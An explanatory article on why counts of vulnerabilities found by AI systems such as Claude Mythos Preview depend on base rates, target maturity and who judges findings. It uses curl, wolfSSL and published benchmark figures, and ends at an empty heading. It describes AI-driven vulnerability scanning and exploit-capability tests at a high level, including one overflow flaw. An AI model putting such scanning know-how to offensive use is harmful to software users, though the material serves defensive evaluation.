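# Why AI vulnerability-finding claims depend on how hard the target was to begin with

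## What a vulnerability-finding claim asserts

Companies whose AI systems search code for security flaws publish the results as counts and percentages. In its November 2026 figures, Anthropic (2026) reports that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked from its Claude models across many open-source projects. One of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, searched curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, and listed five vulnerabilities. But the project's security team confirmed only one of them, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* by curl's founder (Stenberg, 2026).

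Both figures can be accurate, because they describe different code and different people decided what counted as a vulnerability. Understanding either figure requires a few terms from software security and statistics.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and the people who judge them

A bug is a mistake that makes software behave in a way its developers did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone break a security rule the software is meant to keep, for instance by reading another user's data. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product. Under the same rules, behavior with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

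That definition leaves much to judgment. The disclosure policy for curl excludes small memory leaks, transfers that never end, and most cases in which a malicious server only makes curl crash. The curl team reasons that a malicious server can already cause comparable trouble by stalling, and that applications should cope with an ordinary crash. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most critical flaw Anthropic's researchers found with Mythos Preview in the operating system OpenBSD was a remote crash, which takes down the whole machine. If a tool found similar programming errors in curl and OpenBSD, the one in OpenBSD could easily count as a vulnerability and the one in curl as a plain bug.

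Such decisions are up to the maintainers, who look after a project, review changes to it and publish new versions. Some projects pay a bug bounty, a reward for each valid report of a vulnerability, but curl does not. Maintainers and others also rate each vulnerability's severity, usually as low, medium, high or critical, based on how much harm an attacker could do and how easily. Many organizations derive the rating from a numerical scoring system called CVSS, but the curl team refuses to because it considers the scores a poor guide to real severity.

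A CVE record is an entry in a public catalog of vulnerabilities and has an identifier such as CVE-2026-5447. The CVE Program authorizes certain organizations to issue these identifiers, and many of them, including curl, issue them for software they supply themselves. The number of CVE records for a project therefore depends partly on what its own maintainers choose to recognize as vulnerabilities. Records also do not always match findings one to one. For example, Anthropic lists a single flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL under two CVE identifiers.

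Before AI systems were used to find vulnerabilities, much of the search relied on two automated methods, fuzzing and static analysis, and both are still widely used. Fuzzing means feeding a program millions of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. Static analysis means examining the code without running it, typically for patterns that tend to cause bugs. An AI agent can combine elements of both by reading the code, guessing where a flaw might be, and running the program to test the guess.

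### One finding from scan to patch

In March 2026, Mythos Preview discovered CVE-2026-5447, a flaw in wolfSSL, which other programs include to encrypt their network connections. The flaw passed through every stage relevant here.

Carlini and colleagues describe a scan in which the software under test runs in a container with no internet access. The model first rates each of the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that parses raw data from the internet may get a 5. Separate copies of the model then take one file each, starting with the highest-rated, and are prompted, in essence, to find a vulnerability. Each copy either concludes that there is no bug or produces a report and a proof of concept, which is an input or short program that triggers the flaw.

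A vulnerability search produces candidates, which are claims that nobody has yet judged. One candidate concerned a wolfSSL function that copies part of a digital certificate into a fixed-size area of memory. According to Anthropic's record *ANT-2026-VV0PRKKV · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the function checked the length of one small field and then copied a much larger block that contained it. A certificate with a 20-byte identifier and an issuer name of about 4,000 bytes would pass the check, and the function would write thousands of bytes past the end of that memory.

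An automatic check usually comes next. In the procedure of Carlini and colleagues, a fresh copy of the model receives the report and a prompt to confirm that the bug is real and interesting. For memory errors, a tool called AddressSanitizer provides a more mechanical test by detecting invalid memory access while a program runs. Anthropic's researchers used the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 to find 112 bugs that they sent to the makers of the Firefox browser, and they credit AddressSanitizer for the fact that all of them turned out to be real. Such a tool can establish that a memory error happens, but people have to judge whether an attacker could reach the error in normal use and whether the project regards it as a security matter. Some findings don't go through this kind of test. Anthropic's record *ANT-2026-JS5D1Z2X · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes another wolfSSL flaw that static analysis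 found and that nobody had yet reproduced by running the code.

In human triage, someone then reproduces the finding, decides whether it is a vulnerability and rates its severity. Calif, an outside security firm, triaged the certificate flaw and judged it real, but rated it medium where Claude had rated it high. An attacker could exploit it only if the library's users had switched on particular build options and their application re-encoded certificates from untrusted sources, as some interception proxies do. Ordinary certificate checking never reached the faulty code.

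The report went to wolfSSL on March 27, the day Anthropic logged the finding. The maintainers then rated it medium as well. Handling a report can involve a lot of work. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that when he receives a report to curl, he verifies the claim, assesses its importance, writes a patch, works out when the bug entered the code and drafts a public advisory. The wolfSSL developers released their patch on April 8, twelve days after the report, and Anthropic published the details on May 21.

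### Where a headline number comes from

A claim about how many flaws an AI system has found can refer to the count at any of these stages. The table gives the figures for Anthropic's open-source program at two dates. The earlier figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, and the later ones come from Anthropic.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
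|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Advisories issued | 88 | 733 |

The number of candidates per patch fell from 237 in May to 60 in November. The candidate count may greatly overstate the number of vulnerabilities, because it includes tens of thousands of claims that no outside reviewer has examined. The patch count is almost certainly too low, because maintainers need time to write and release a fix. Anthropic calls the patch count the more reliable measure of impact, though a lagging one.

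The rows are also less like a funnel than they look. Of the 5,087 findings in the November count of reports, Anthropic sent 3,225 straight to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. "Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer replied, not that they agreed. Advisories outnumber patches in November partly because one finding can have both a CVE record and a GitHub advisory. Totals can also fall from one month to the next. The November count of reports was lower than October's, mainly because many reported findings had proved to be duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

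Writers have used figures from nearly every row. eWeek's headline, *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, uses the candidate count, qualified only by the word "potential". Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on to a security mailing list Anthropic's statement that it had "disclosed" 1,596 vulnerabilities. Many readers would take that word to mean that the details were public, but Anthropic had reported the flaws privately to maintainers. The security company VulnCheck searched for CVE records and found 75 that mentioned Anthropic, 40 that credited its researchers, and one explicitly attributed to Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic first gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview.

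### Real flaws and reported flaws

Suppose a project contains 1,000 functions, the small units into which programmers divide code, and 10 of them are vulnerable. The base rate, which is the share of functions that are vulnerable, is 1%. A tool examines all 1,000 functions and reports 40 as vulnerable.

| | Vulnerable | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Not reported | 2 | 958 | 960 |
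| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The columns give two measures. Sensitivity, which computer scientists often call recall, is the share of real vulnerabilities that the tool reports, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound functions that it wrongly flags, here 32 of 990, or 3.2%.

The top row gives two more measures. Precision is the share of reports that are correct (8 of 40, or 20%). The false discovery rate is the remaining share, the reports that are wrong (32 of 40, or 80%).

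People often say "false-positive rate" when they mean the false discovery rate, but in this example the first is 3.2% and the second is 80%. A maintainer who complains that four in five reports are worthless and a developer who boasts that the tool clears 97% of sound code may be describing the same scan. "True positive rate" is also ambiguous. Statisticians use it as another name for sensitivity, but Anthropic's glossary uses it for the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed, which is precision. The 94.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities Claude missed.

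In real code, nobody can fill in the lower row of the table. Reviewers can sort a scan's reports into right and wrong, but the flaws the tool missed stay unknown until someone else finds them, so published results from live projects almost always concern precision. To measure sensitivity, an evaluator needs code in which the vulnerabilities are already known.

Another weakness of the false-positive rate is that it depends on the unit of counting. Suppose the 1,000 functions sit in 100 files, with the ten vulnerable functions in ten separate files and the 32 false alarms spread over 32 of the other 90. The rate per file is then 36%, even though the tool's reports are the same and precision is still 20%.

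### Target maturity and tests of dangerous capability

The target is the code that a tool searches, at a stated version. Target maturity is how thoroughly people and tools have already searched that code and fixed what they found. Carlini and colleagues focused on mature targets because almost all the trivial bugs in heavily audited code are gone, so finding a new one is good evidence of skill. For the same reason, finding few bugs in mature code is weak evidence that a tool lacks skill.

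A mature target should yield fewer findings, but maturity alone doesn't determine how many. In *How Claude Mythos Preview helped harden wolfSSL*, the company behind the wolfSSL library lists its earlier precautions: fuzzing, static analysis, outside audits, its own AI tools, and thousands of dollars a month spent on testing with Claude Opus and other models. Mythos Preview's findings still led to eight CVE records. The library's size may have contributed, since more code leaves more places where a flaw can survive. The company puts the library at around 2,000,000 lines, compared with 176,000 for curl.

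A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm. In cybersecurity, that means finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, which are working attacks that use them. Help Net Security describes a test in which Anthropic gave each model five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice and Mythos Preview 181 times. Differences in the code cannot explain this gap because both models faced the same flaws, whereas a count of findings from a live project includes no such comparison.

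### Questions to put to a claim

- Which target did the system search, and at what version? The curl scan covered about 178,000 lines at one saved state of the code. The denominator deserves a look as well. Help Net Security gave 281 as the number of projects that Anthropic had searched by May, but that was the number that had received reports; the scan took in more than 1,000, according to eWeek. The average is 82 candidates per project on the smaller figure and at most 23 on the larger.

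- Who had searched it before, and with what? A useful answer covers earlier AI tools as well as fuzzers and human audits, and whether the maintainers had repaired what those searches turned up.

- Who judged the findings, and at which stage did someone take the count? The judge may be the model itself, a firm that the developer hired, or the maintainers.

- What was the budget? The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and yielded several dozen other findings, by the account of Carlini and colleagues. The run that hit on the remote crash cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

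## Working out precision from the base rate

In the 1,000-function example, the tool cleared 97% of the sound functions, yet four in five of its reports were wrong. Sound functions outnumbered vulnerable ones by 99 to 1, so the 3% it wrongly flagged outnumbered the real flaws it found. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, gives the precision for any mix of sound and vulnerable code.

### The formula and three base rates

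The number of correct reports is the sensitivity times the number of vulnerable functions. The number of false reports is the false-positive rate times the number of sound functions. Dividing the correct reports by the sum of the two gives the precision, and the total number of functions cancels out:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

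In the earlier example, sensitivity is 80%, the false-positive rate is 3.2% and the base rate is 1%, so precision is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.032), or 20%.

The rule is easier to use with odds. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99 that a given function is vulnerable. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here about 25, and a report multiplies the odds by that amount:

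odds after a report = odds before the scan × likelihood ratio

The odds rise to 25 to 99, or about 1 to 4, which again gives a precision of 20%. The starting odds describe the target and the likelihood ratio describes the tool, but the ratio applies only to similar code because sensitivity can also change from one target to another.

A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 15% has a likelihood ratio of 6. The table shows the results such a detector would produce on 100,000 functions at three base rates.

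| Base rate | Vulnerable functions | Correct reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 7,500 | 86% |
| 2.7% | 2,682 | 2,414 | 14,598 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 14,985 | 0.6% |

Many test sets have a base rate of 50%. The 2.7% rate comes from the test set of PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions introduced in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024). In that test set, 695 of 25,911 functions are vulnerable. The 0.1% rate is an assumption about code in which flaws are rare. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of about 1 in 500 functions for C code by experienced developers. At that rate, the detector's precision would be 1.2%.

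The formula also gives the false-positive rate needed for a given precision. At a base rate of 0.1%, a detector with 90% sensitivity needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 to reach 90% precision. The false-positive rate of the detector in the table is 1,500 times higher. Raising that detector's sensitivity to 100% would increase its precision only from 0.60% to 0.66%.

The same problem arose long before language models in intrusion detection, where software watches a network or computer for signs of an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day. If the site has two attacks a day and each leaves ten records, 20 of the million records come from attacks, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. A system that flagged every attack record and only 1 in 100,000 harmless ones would still be right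 in only 66% of its alarms. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless records, that share would drop to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor was the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than the ability to recognize attacks.

The same arithmetic applies to tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 caught 84% of fabricated references and wrongly flagged 41% of valid ones. If 2% of references are fabricated, only about 4% of the model's flags would be correct.

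### False-positive rates of frontier models

A false-positive rate of 15% is at the low end of what researchers have measured for general-purpose models on single functions. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models on 150 functions in C, Java and Python. Its counts imply that 78 of the functions were vulnerable and 72 were not. The last column of the table applies each model's likelihood ratio to PrimeVul's base rate, assuming the ratio would stay the same there.

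| Model | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision in the test | Precision at 2.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 5.3 | 82% | 15% | 5.4 | 85% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 28% | 3.2 | 78% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 36% | 2.5 | 73% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 33% | 2.2 | 71% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 43% | 2.1 | 70% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 46% | 2.0 | 68% | 5% |
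| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 85% | 10% | 8.7 | 90% | 19% |

Dahiya and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, because they built the specialized model in the bottom row and argue that cybersecurity needs such models. That model wrongly flagged 7 of the 72 sound functions and Codex 5.3 flagged 11, a difference of only four. The sensitivities may be slightly understated, because a model got credit for a vulnerable function only if it also named the exact type of weakness.

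Results differed by language. On C code, four of the six general models caught at least 95% of the vulnerable functions, but their precision was 58% or less, which means they flagged nearly everything. The C results matter here because curl and wolfSSL are written mainly in C.

These figures come from models that read one function and gave a verdict, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would perform if it could read the rest of the project and run the program. They also leave out Claude Mythos Preview, which Dahiya and colleagues asked to test but could not access.

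### Balanced test sets and patched pairs

In a balanced test set, the odds that a function is vulnerable are 1 to 1, so even a tool that flags every function has a precision of 50%, a sensitivity of 100%, and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.67. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) uses a test set of only vulnerable functions, so every flag is correct and precision is always 100%.

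Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, makes a poor tool look good when vulnerable functions are rare. A tool that flags nothing would be 97.3% accurate on PrimeVul's test set. One of the small models that Ding and colleagues trained on an older dataset and tested on PrimeVul also reached 97.3%, but its F1 score was 0.02.

Ding and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter measure, the share of vulnerable functions that a detector misses when its false-positive rate is at most 0.5%. The models they trained on PrimeVul missed about 90%. Those models are now obsolete, but the measure is still useful. A detector that caught 90% of vulnerable functions at that limit would have a precision of 83% at PrimeVul's base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be only 15%, so even this limit is too loose for code in which flaws are very rare.

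PrimeVul also contains pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable function and its fixed version, which share at least 80% of their text. A detector gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. It gets the pair wrong if it flags both, clears both, or flags only the fixed one.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran seven models on six sets of pairs, and the models got between 6% and 25% of the pairs right. On the largest set (1,000 pairs), GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 score of the seven, even though it flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and got only 11% right. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged both in 53% and got 18% right. Across all the results, F1 correlated strongly with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions (rank correlation 0.86) and almost not at all with the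 share it got right (0.16).

A detector that flags functions by coin toss gets 25% of pairs right by flagging only the vulnerable version, and reverses another 25% by flagging only the fixed one. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones. The difference equals the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, and it is zero for any detector that guesses. GPT-5.2 flagged 93% of the vulnerable versions and 84% of the fixed ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ratio of 1.3.

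Those ratios would not predict the results of scanning a whole project well, because most sound functions there don't resemble vulnerable ones. Pairs test only whether a verdict depends on the flaw itself or on the code around it. An ordinary test set can hide this difference. In PrimeVul, long functions are more often vulnerable than short ones, so a detector can score well just by rating long functions as risky. Fixes usually add code, so such a detector will tend to rate the fixed version as more dangerous.

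*Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeBERT, a small model trained to detect vulnerabilities, on 133 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions in which the fix had made the function longer. CodeBERT rated the vulnerable version as riskier in only 12% of the pairs. When the researchers padded the vulnerable versions with irrelevant comments until they were longer than the fixed ones, the share rose to 91%.

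Some flaws depend on how other code calls a function, but the function's text alone often contains enough information to tell the vulnerable and non-vulnerable versions apart, even where a model's stated verdict doesn't reflect it. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of open models, and in pairs of equal length it rated the vulnerable version higher 78% of the time.

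### Filters in series

Developers usually run the reports from a first scan through a filter, which discards those that seem false, before sending the rest to a maintainer. The scan's precision becomes the filter's base rate. If the scan and the filter make independent errors, their likelihood ratios multiply.

Suppose the detector with a likelihood ratio of 6 scans a million functions, of which 1,000 are vulnerable. It produces 900 correct reports and 149,850 false ones. A filter that keeps 90% of the correct reports and removes 95% of the false ones has a likelihood ratio of 18. It leaves 810 correct reports and about 7,500 false ones, so precision rises from 0.6% to about 10%. A second independent filter of the same quality would raise precision to 66%. Each filter also discards some real vulnerabilities, so using both would reduce overall sensitivity from 90% to 73%.

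Some systems deliberately flag too much at first, then check what they flagged. The first stage of the pipeline in *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats all data from outside a function as hostile. Later stages trace where the data comes from, argue for and against each suspicion, and check those arguments against the code. The system got 122 of 435 PrimeVul pairs right, compared with 96 for the best competing system.

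The best evidence that filters work in practice comes from Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 alarms that the company's static analyzer had raised in its advertising software. Reviewers had judged 105 to be real bugs, though not necessarily vulnerabilities, and 328 to be false alarms. The best filter used static analysis to find the conditions under which the program could reach the suspected bug, then had a language model judge whether those conditions could hold. With four different models, it removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept 75% to 88% of the real bugs, giving likelihood ratios of about 15 to 40.

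The method mattered more than the model. With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4 kept 83% of the real bugs but removed only 26% of the false alarms, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1. The same model had a ratio of about 15 when it was part of the best filter.

After filtering, 83% to 93% of the remaining alarms were real. That result depends on a base rate of 24%, which was higher than in Tencent's daily work. Du and colleagues report that, before they excluded records with missing code or other problems, more than 90% of alarms were false. At a base rate of 10%, the same filters would give a precision of roughly 62% to 81%.

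Likelihood ratios multiply only if the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Two systems built on similar models may flag the same harmless code, and Dahiya and colleagues found some non-vulnerable functions that every model in their test flagged. Suppose 20% of the 149,850 false reports in the example would get past any filter of this type. The first filter would then leave about 36,000 false reports instead of 7,500, and precision would be 2.2% instead of 10%. A second filter of the same type would raise precision only to 2.4%, compared with 66% if the errors were independent.

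Errors can also spread when one stage uses another's output. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) gave language models functions to audit along with notes from a static analyzer, some of them deliberately falsified. The models' detection rate for real vulnerabilities was up to 19 percentage points lower when a note wrongly stated that a safety check was present than when the notes were true. Accuracy never fell significantly when a note wrongly stated that a check was missing, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Later stages are therefore more likely to catch an early false alarm than an early false assurance.

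Liu and Gao also had the model verify each note in a separate step before the audit. This recovered 12 percentage points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for another was about half as large and not statistically significant. A filter that uses a different kind of evidence, such as whether the program crashes when run, is less likely to repeat the mistakes of a model that has only read the code.

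### Choosing the unit

A base rate depends on the unit being counted. In the earlier example, the ten vulnerable functions were in ten of the project's 100 files. If every function has ten lines and each vulnerable one has a single faulty line, the base rate is 0.1% of lines, 1% of functions, 10% of files and 100% of projects.

Every number in the formula has to refer to the same unit. Combining the base rate per file (10%) with the false-positive rate per function (3.2%) would give a precision of 73%, although only 8 of the tool's 40 reports are correct.

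Each unit has its own drawbacks:

- **Line:** A line shows a maintainer exactly where to look, but a missing check has no line of its own.

- **Function:** Some flaws involve several functions, none of which is clearly vulnerable by itself. Ding and colleagues give race conditions as an example, in which the result depends on the order in which parts of a program happen to run.

- **File:** One file can contain many flaws, and a correct verdict on the file may hide the ones that a tool missed. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in C files that had one flaw each, but only 39% in files that had nine.

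- **Project:** Almost any large project has some vulnerability, so a yes-or-no verdict is useless, and evaluators judge individual reports instead. For *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), OpenAI's Codex judged up to 300 reports per tool and project. This yields a false discovery rate, but no false-positive rate, because nobody has counted the sound units.

Even with the unit fixed, the base rate depends on how researchers select and label the code. Guo and colleagues list two datasets of functions from FFmpeg, a program for processing audio and video, with 51% of functions labeled vulnerable in the first and 3.7% in the second. The detector with a likelihood ratio of 6 would have a precision of 86% on the first and 19% on the second. Wrong labels may explain part of the gap. When Ding and colleagues checked 50 functions labeled vulnerable in a collection that includes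 the first dataset, they agreed with only 24% of the labels.

The base rate also varies within a single dataset. Bian and colleagues divided PrimeVul's training functions into five groups by length and found that 0.27% of the shortest were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest. If the detector worked equally well on both groups, its precision would be 1.6% on the shortest functions and 38% on the longest. Carlini and colleagues use such differences by having Mythos Preview rate a project's files and search the most promising ones first. If the ratings are any good, precision will be higher for the early findings than for the later ones, even though the model is no better at judging the code.

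## Allowing for earlier searches of the same code

The calculations so far held each detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate fixed and changed only the base rate. On that assumption, precision is lower in a mature target only because fewer flaws remain. But an earlier search also changes which flaws remain. People and tools usually find the obvious ones first, so the remaining flaws are harder to find on average, and the same tool will miss a larger share of them.

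### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medical researchers know this problem from tests that perform well in one group of patients and badly in another. Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that a study can give misleading results about a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) attributes the effect to the fact that most diseases come in degrees and every test has some error. A test is more likely to miss a mildly ill patient than a severely ill one. Its sensitivity, false-positive rate and likelihood ratio therefore all depend on how many borderline cases the group contains.

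Petraco, Dehbi and colleagues (2018) isolated this mechanism in *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* by simulating a rapid cholesterol test. They gave the test practically the same measurement error in two groups of simulated patients. Cholesterol levels varied widely in the first group, while most patients in the second were close to the cut-off between normal and high. Sensitivity fell from 95% in the first group to 84% in the second, and the likelihood ratio fell from about 24 to 4.4.

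Infections in real patients are a close parallel to flaws that are hard to see. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, had the same experienced pathologists look for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in tissue samples from Portugal and Mozambique. A DNA test showed who was infected. The pathologists recognized 96% of the infections in the Portuguese samples but only 66% in the Mozambican ones, probably because the bacteria were sparser there.

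A better-known example is an exercise test for heart disease, which Moons and colleagues studied in 295 patients with chest pain for *Limitations of sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem* (1997). The likelihood ratio was 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure. Only seven patients without heart disease tested positive, so this difference could be due to chance. The evidence for a difference by severity is stronger. The test detected 39% of patients with one diseased artery, 58% of those with two and 77% of those with three.

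Such effects are common but not universal. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones). In about a third of them, a test's sensitivity or false-positive rate was associated with how common the disease was.

Correcting only for the base rate can therefore give the wrong answer. In a hypothetical example by Usher-Smith and colleagues, a doctor wants to test patients of whom 10% have a bacterial infection. One study of the test compared hospital patients who had clear infections with people from an orthopedic clinic, and reported a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. At a base rate of 10%, the test's precision would be 78%. A second study, in the general population, reported a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 8%, which would make the precision 50%. A benchmark that mixes obvious vulnerabilities with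 clean code could mislead in the same way as the first study.

But the likelihood ratio doesn't always fall when a condition is rarer. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) compared smear tests for cervical cancer in routine screening, where 5% of women had abnormal tissue, and in a referral clinic, where 62% did. Sensitivity was lower in screening (70% versus 93%), but so was the false-positive rate (6% versus 40%). The likelihood ratio was 12.3 in screening and 2.3 in the clinic. Part of the gap arose because the pathologists knew each patient's history. When they read the slides without it, the ratios were 9.0 and 3.9.

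The medical evidence gives reason to expect that sensitivity will fall as the easier flaws in software disappear. It doesn't settle whether false alarms will rise or fall. Well-kept code may contain less that looks suspicious, but a mature project also contains many repaired functions, and Cichoń and Dmitruk found that models often still flag those.

### A depletion model

Suppose a target contains 100 flaws. A scan has an 80% chance of finding each of the 60 easy ones, a 30% chance for each of the 30 medium ones and a 5% chance for each of the 10 hard ones. Every scan also produces 30 false findings, and the maintainers fix all the real flaws it finds before the next scan. The table shows the average results of three identical scans.

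| Scan | Easy, medium and hard flaws present | Real flaws found | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60, 30, 10 | 57.5 | 58% | 66% |
| Second | 12, 21, 9.5 | 16.4 | 39% | 35% |
| Third | 2.4, 14.7, 9.0 | 6.8 | 26% | 18% |

The tool is the same each time, but someone who saw only the third scan might think it was poor, since it missed three-quarters of the flaws and more than four in five of its findings were wrong.

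Precision falls with each scan in this model because fewer flaws remain, which lowers the base rate, and because the remaining flaws are harder to find, which lowers sensitivity. If all 100 flaws had the same 57.5% chance of discovery, precision would have fallen to 45% in the second scan and 26% in the third. Uneven difficulty lowers it further, to 35% and 18%.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that each scan has a fresh chance of finding every remaining flaw. This is reasonable for an AI agent such as Mythos Preview, which can take a different path each time. But a static analyzer with fixed rules gives the same output each time it scans the same code, so if it found 57.5 of the flaws in its first scan, a second scan would find none of the others.

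Repairs between scans also affect the results. If the maintainers had repaired nothing, each scan would have found 57.5 real flaws on average and precision would have stayed at 66%, but only 16.4 of the flaws in the second scan would have been new. A developer who adds up the findings of several scans without removing duplicates can make a target look much less mature than it is.

The assumption of 30 false findings per scan is the least certain. That number might fall if maintainers rewrite confusing code or add comments explaining why it is safe. If it halved each time, to 15 and then 7.5, precision would be 52% in the second scan and 47% in the third. If it fell as fast as the number of real findings, precision would stay at 66%. A tool might also make the same 30 mistakes every time. Maintainers who kept a list of rejected claims could then discard the repeats automatically, and every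 new finding would be real.

The number of false findings could also rise. If the tool flags one in five of the places where the maintainers have just repaired a flaw, the second scan gains 11.5 false findings and its precision falls from 35% to 28%. Repeated searching is therefore likely, but not certain, to lower precision. It will lower sensitivity as long as some flaws are harder to find than others and the easier ones are removed first.

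### Estimating how many flaws remain

Nobody knows how many flaws a real target has, but two separate searches of the same version can provide an estimate. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later checks how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one search finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second search found 12 of the first search's 40, or 30%. If it found the same share of all the flaws, its 30 findings are 30% of the total, which must be 100:

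estimated total = (first search × second search) ÷ flaws in common = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

The two searches found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap, since the estimated total would be 150 with 8 flaws in common and 75 with 16. Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw, which isn't always obvious.

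Uneven difficulty usually makes the estimate too low. In the depletion model, two scans with no repairs in between would find 57.5 flaws each, with about 41 in common. The second scan finds 72% of the first scan's flaws but only 57.5% of all flaws, because the first scan's flaws are mostly easy ones. The formula therefore gives a total of 80 instead of 100. Together, the scans find 74 different flaws, so the estimate implies that fewer than seven are left, when the real number is 26. The error is worst for the hard flaws, which a more capable tool might find.

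The opposite error occurs when the searches have different strengths. Imagine 50 flaws that suit fuzzing and 50 that suit reading the code. If each method finds 80% of the flaws that suit it and 20% of the others, both find 50 flaws but have only 16 in common. The formula then estimates a total of 156 flaws, when there are only 100. Capture–recapture therefore gives a lower limit only when both searches tend to miss the same flaws.

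A discovery curve instead uses the pace of discovery to estimate how many flaws are left. An analyst plots the number of flaws found against time or effort, fits a curve and extends it. In the depletion model, the first scan found 57.5 flaws and the second 16.4. If every scan found the same share of the remaining flaws, the total would again be about 80. But the model's third scan brings the number found to nearly 81, with 19 flaws still in the code. Like capture–recapture, the curve underestimates the total here, because the rapid early decline mostly reflects the loss of the easy flaws.

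The best-known use of such a curve concerns OpenBSD, whose developers have long made security a priority. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter asked whether the system became more secure between 1998 and 2005. They focused on flaws already present in the May 1998 release. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The researchers tried seven statistical models, and only one fitted acceptably. Using that model, they estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found by the end of the period.

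The decline is good evidence that repeated searching uses up the flaws in a fixed body of code. The estimate of 67.6% is much weaker because Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were searching, how long they spent or how skilled they were. A loss of interest could therefore have produced a similar curve. The number of people at work can vary. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing vulnerability fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

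Developers of AI systems are in a better position because they can record the number of runs and the cost. They could avoid most of the problem by plotting the number of new flaws found per hundred runs on one saved version of the code. This would still only let them estimate how many flaws that system could eventually find when used in the same way.

### Maturity relative to the method

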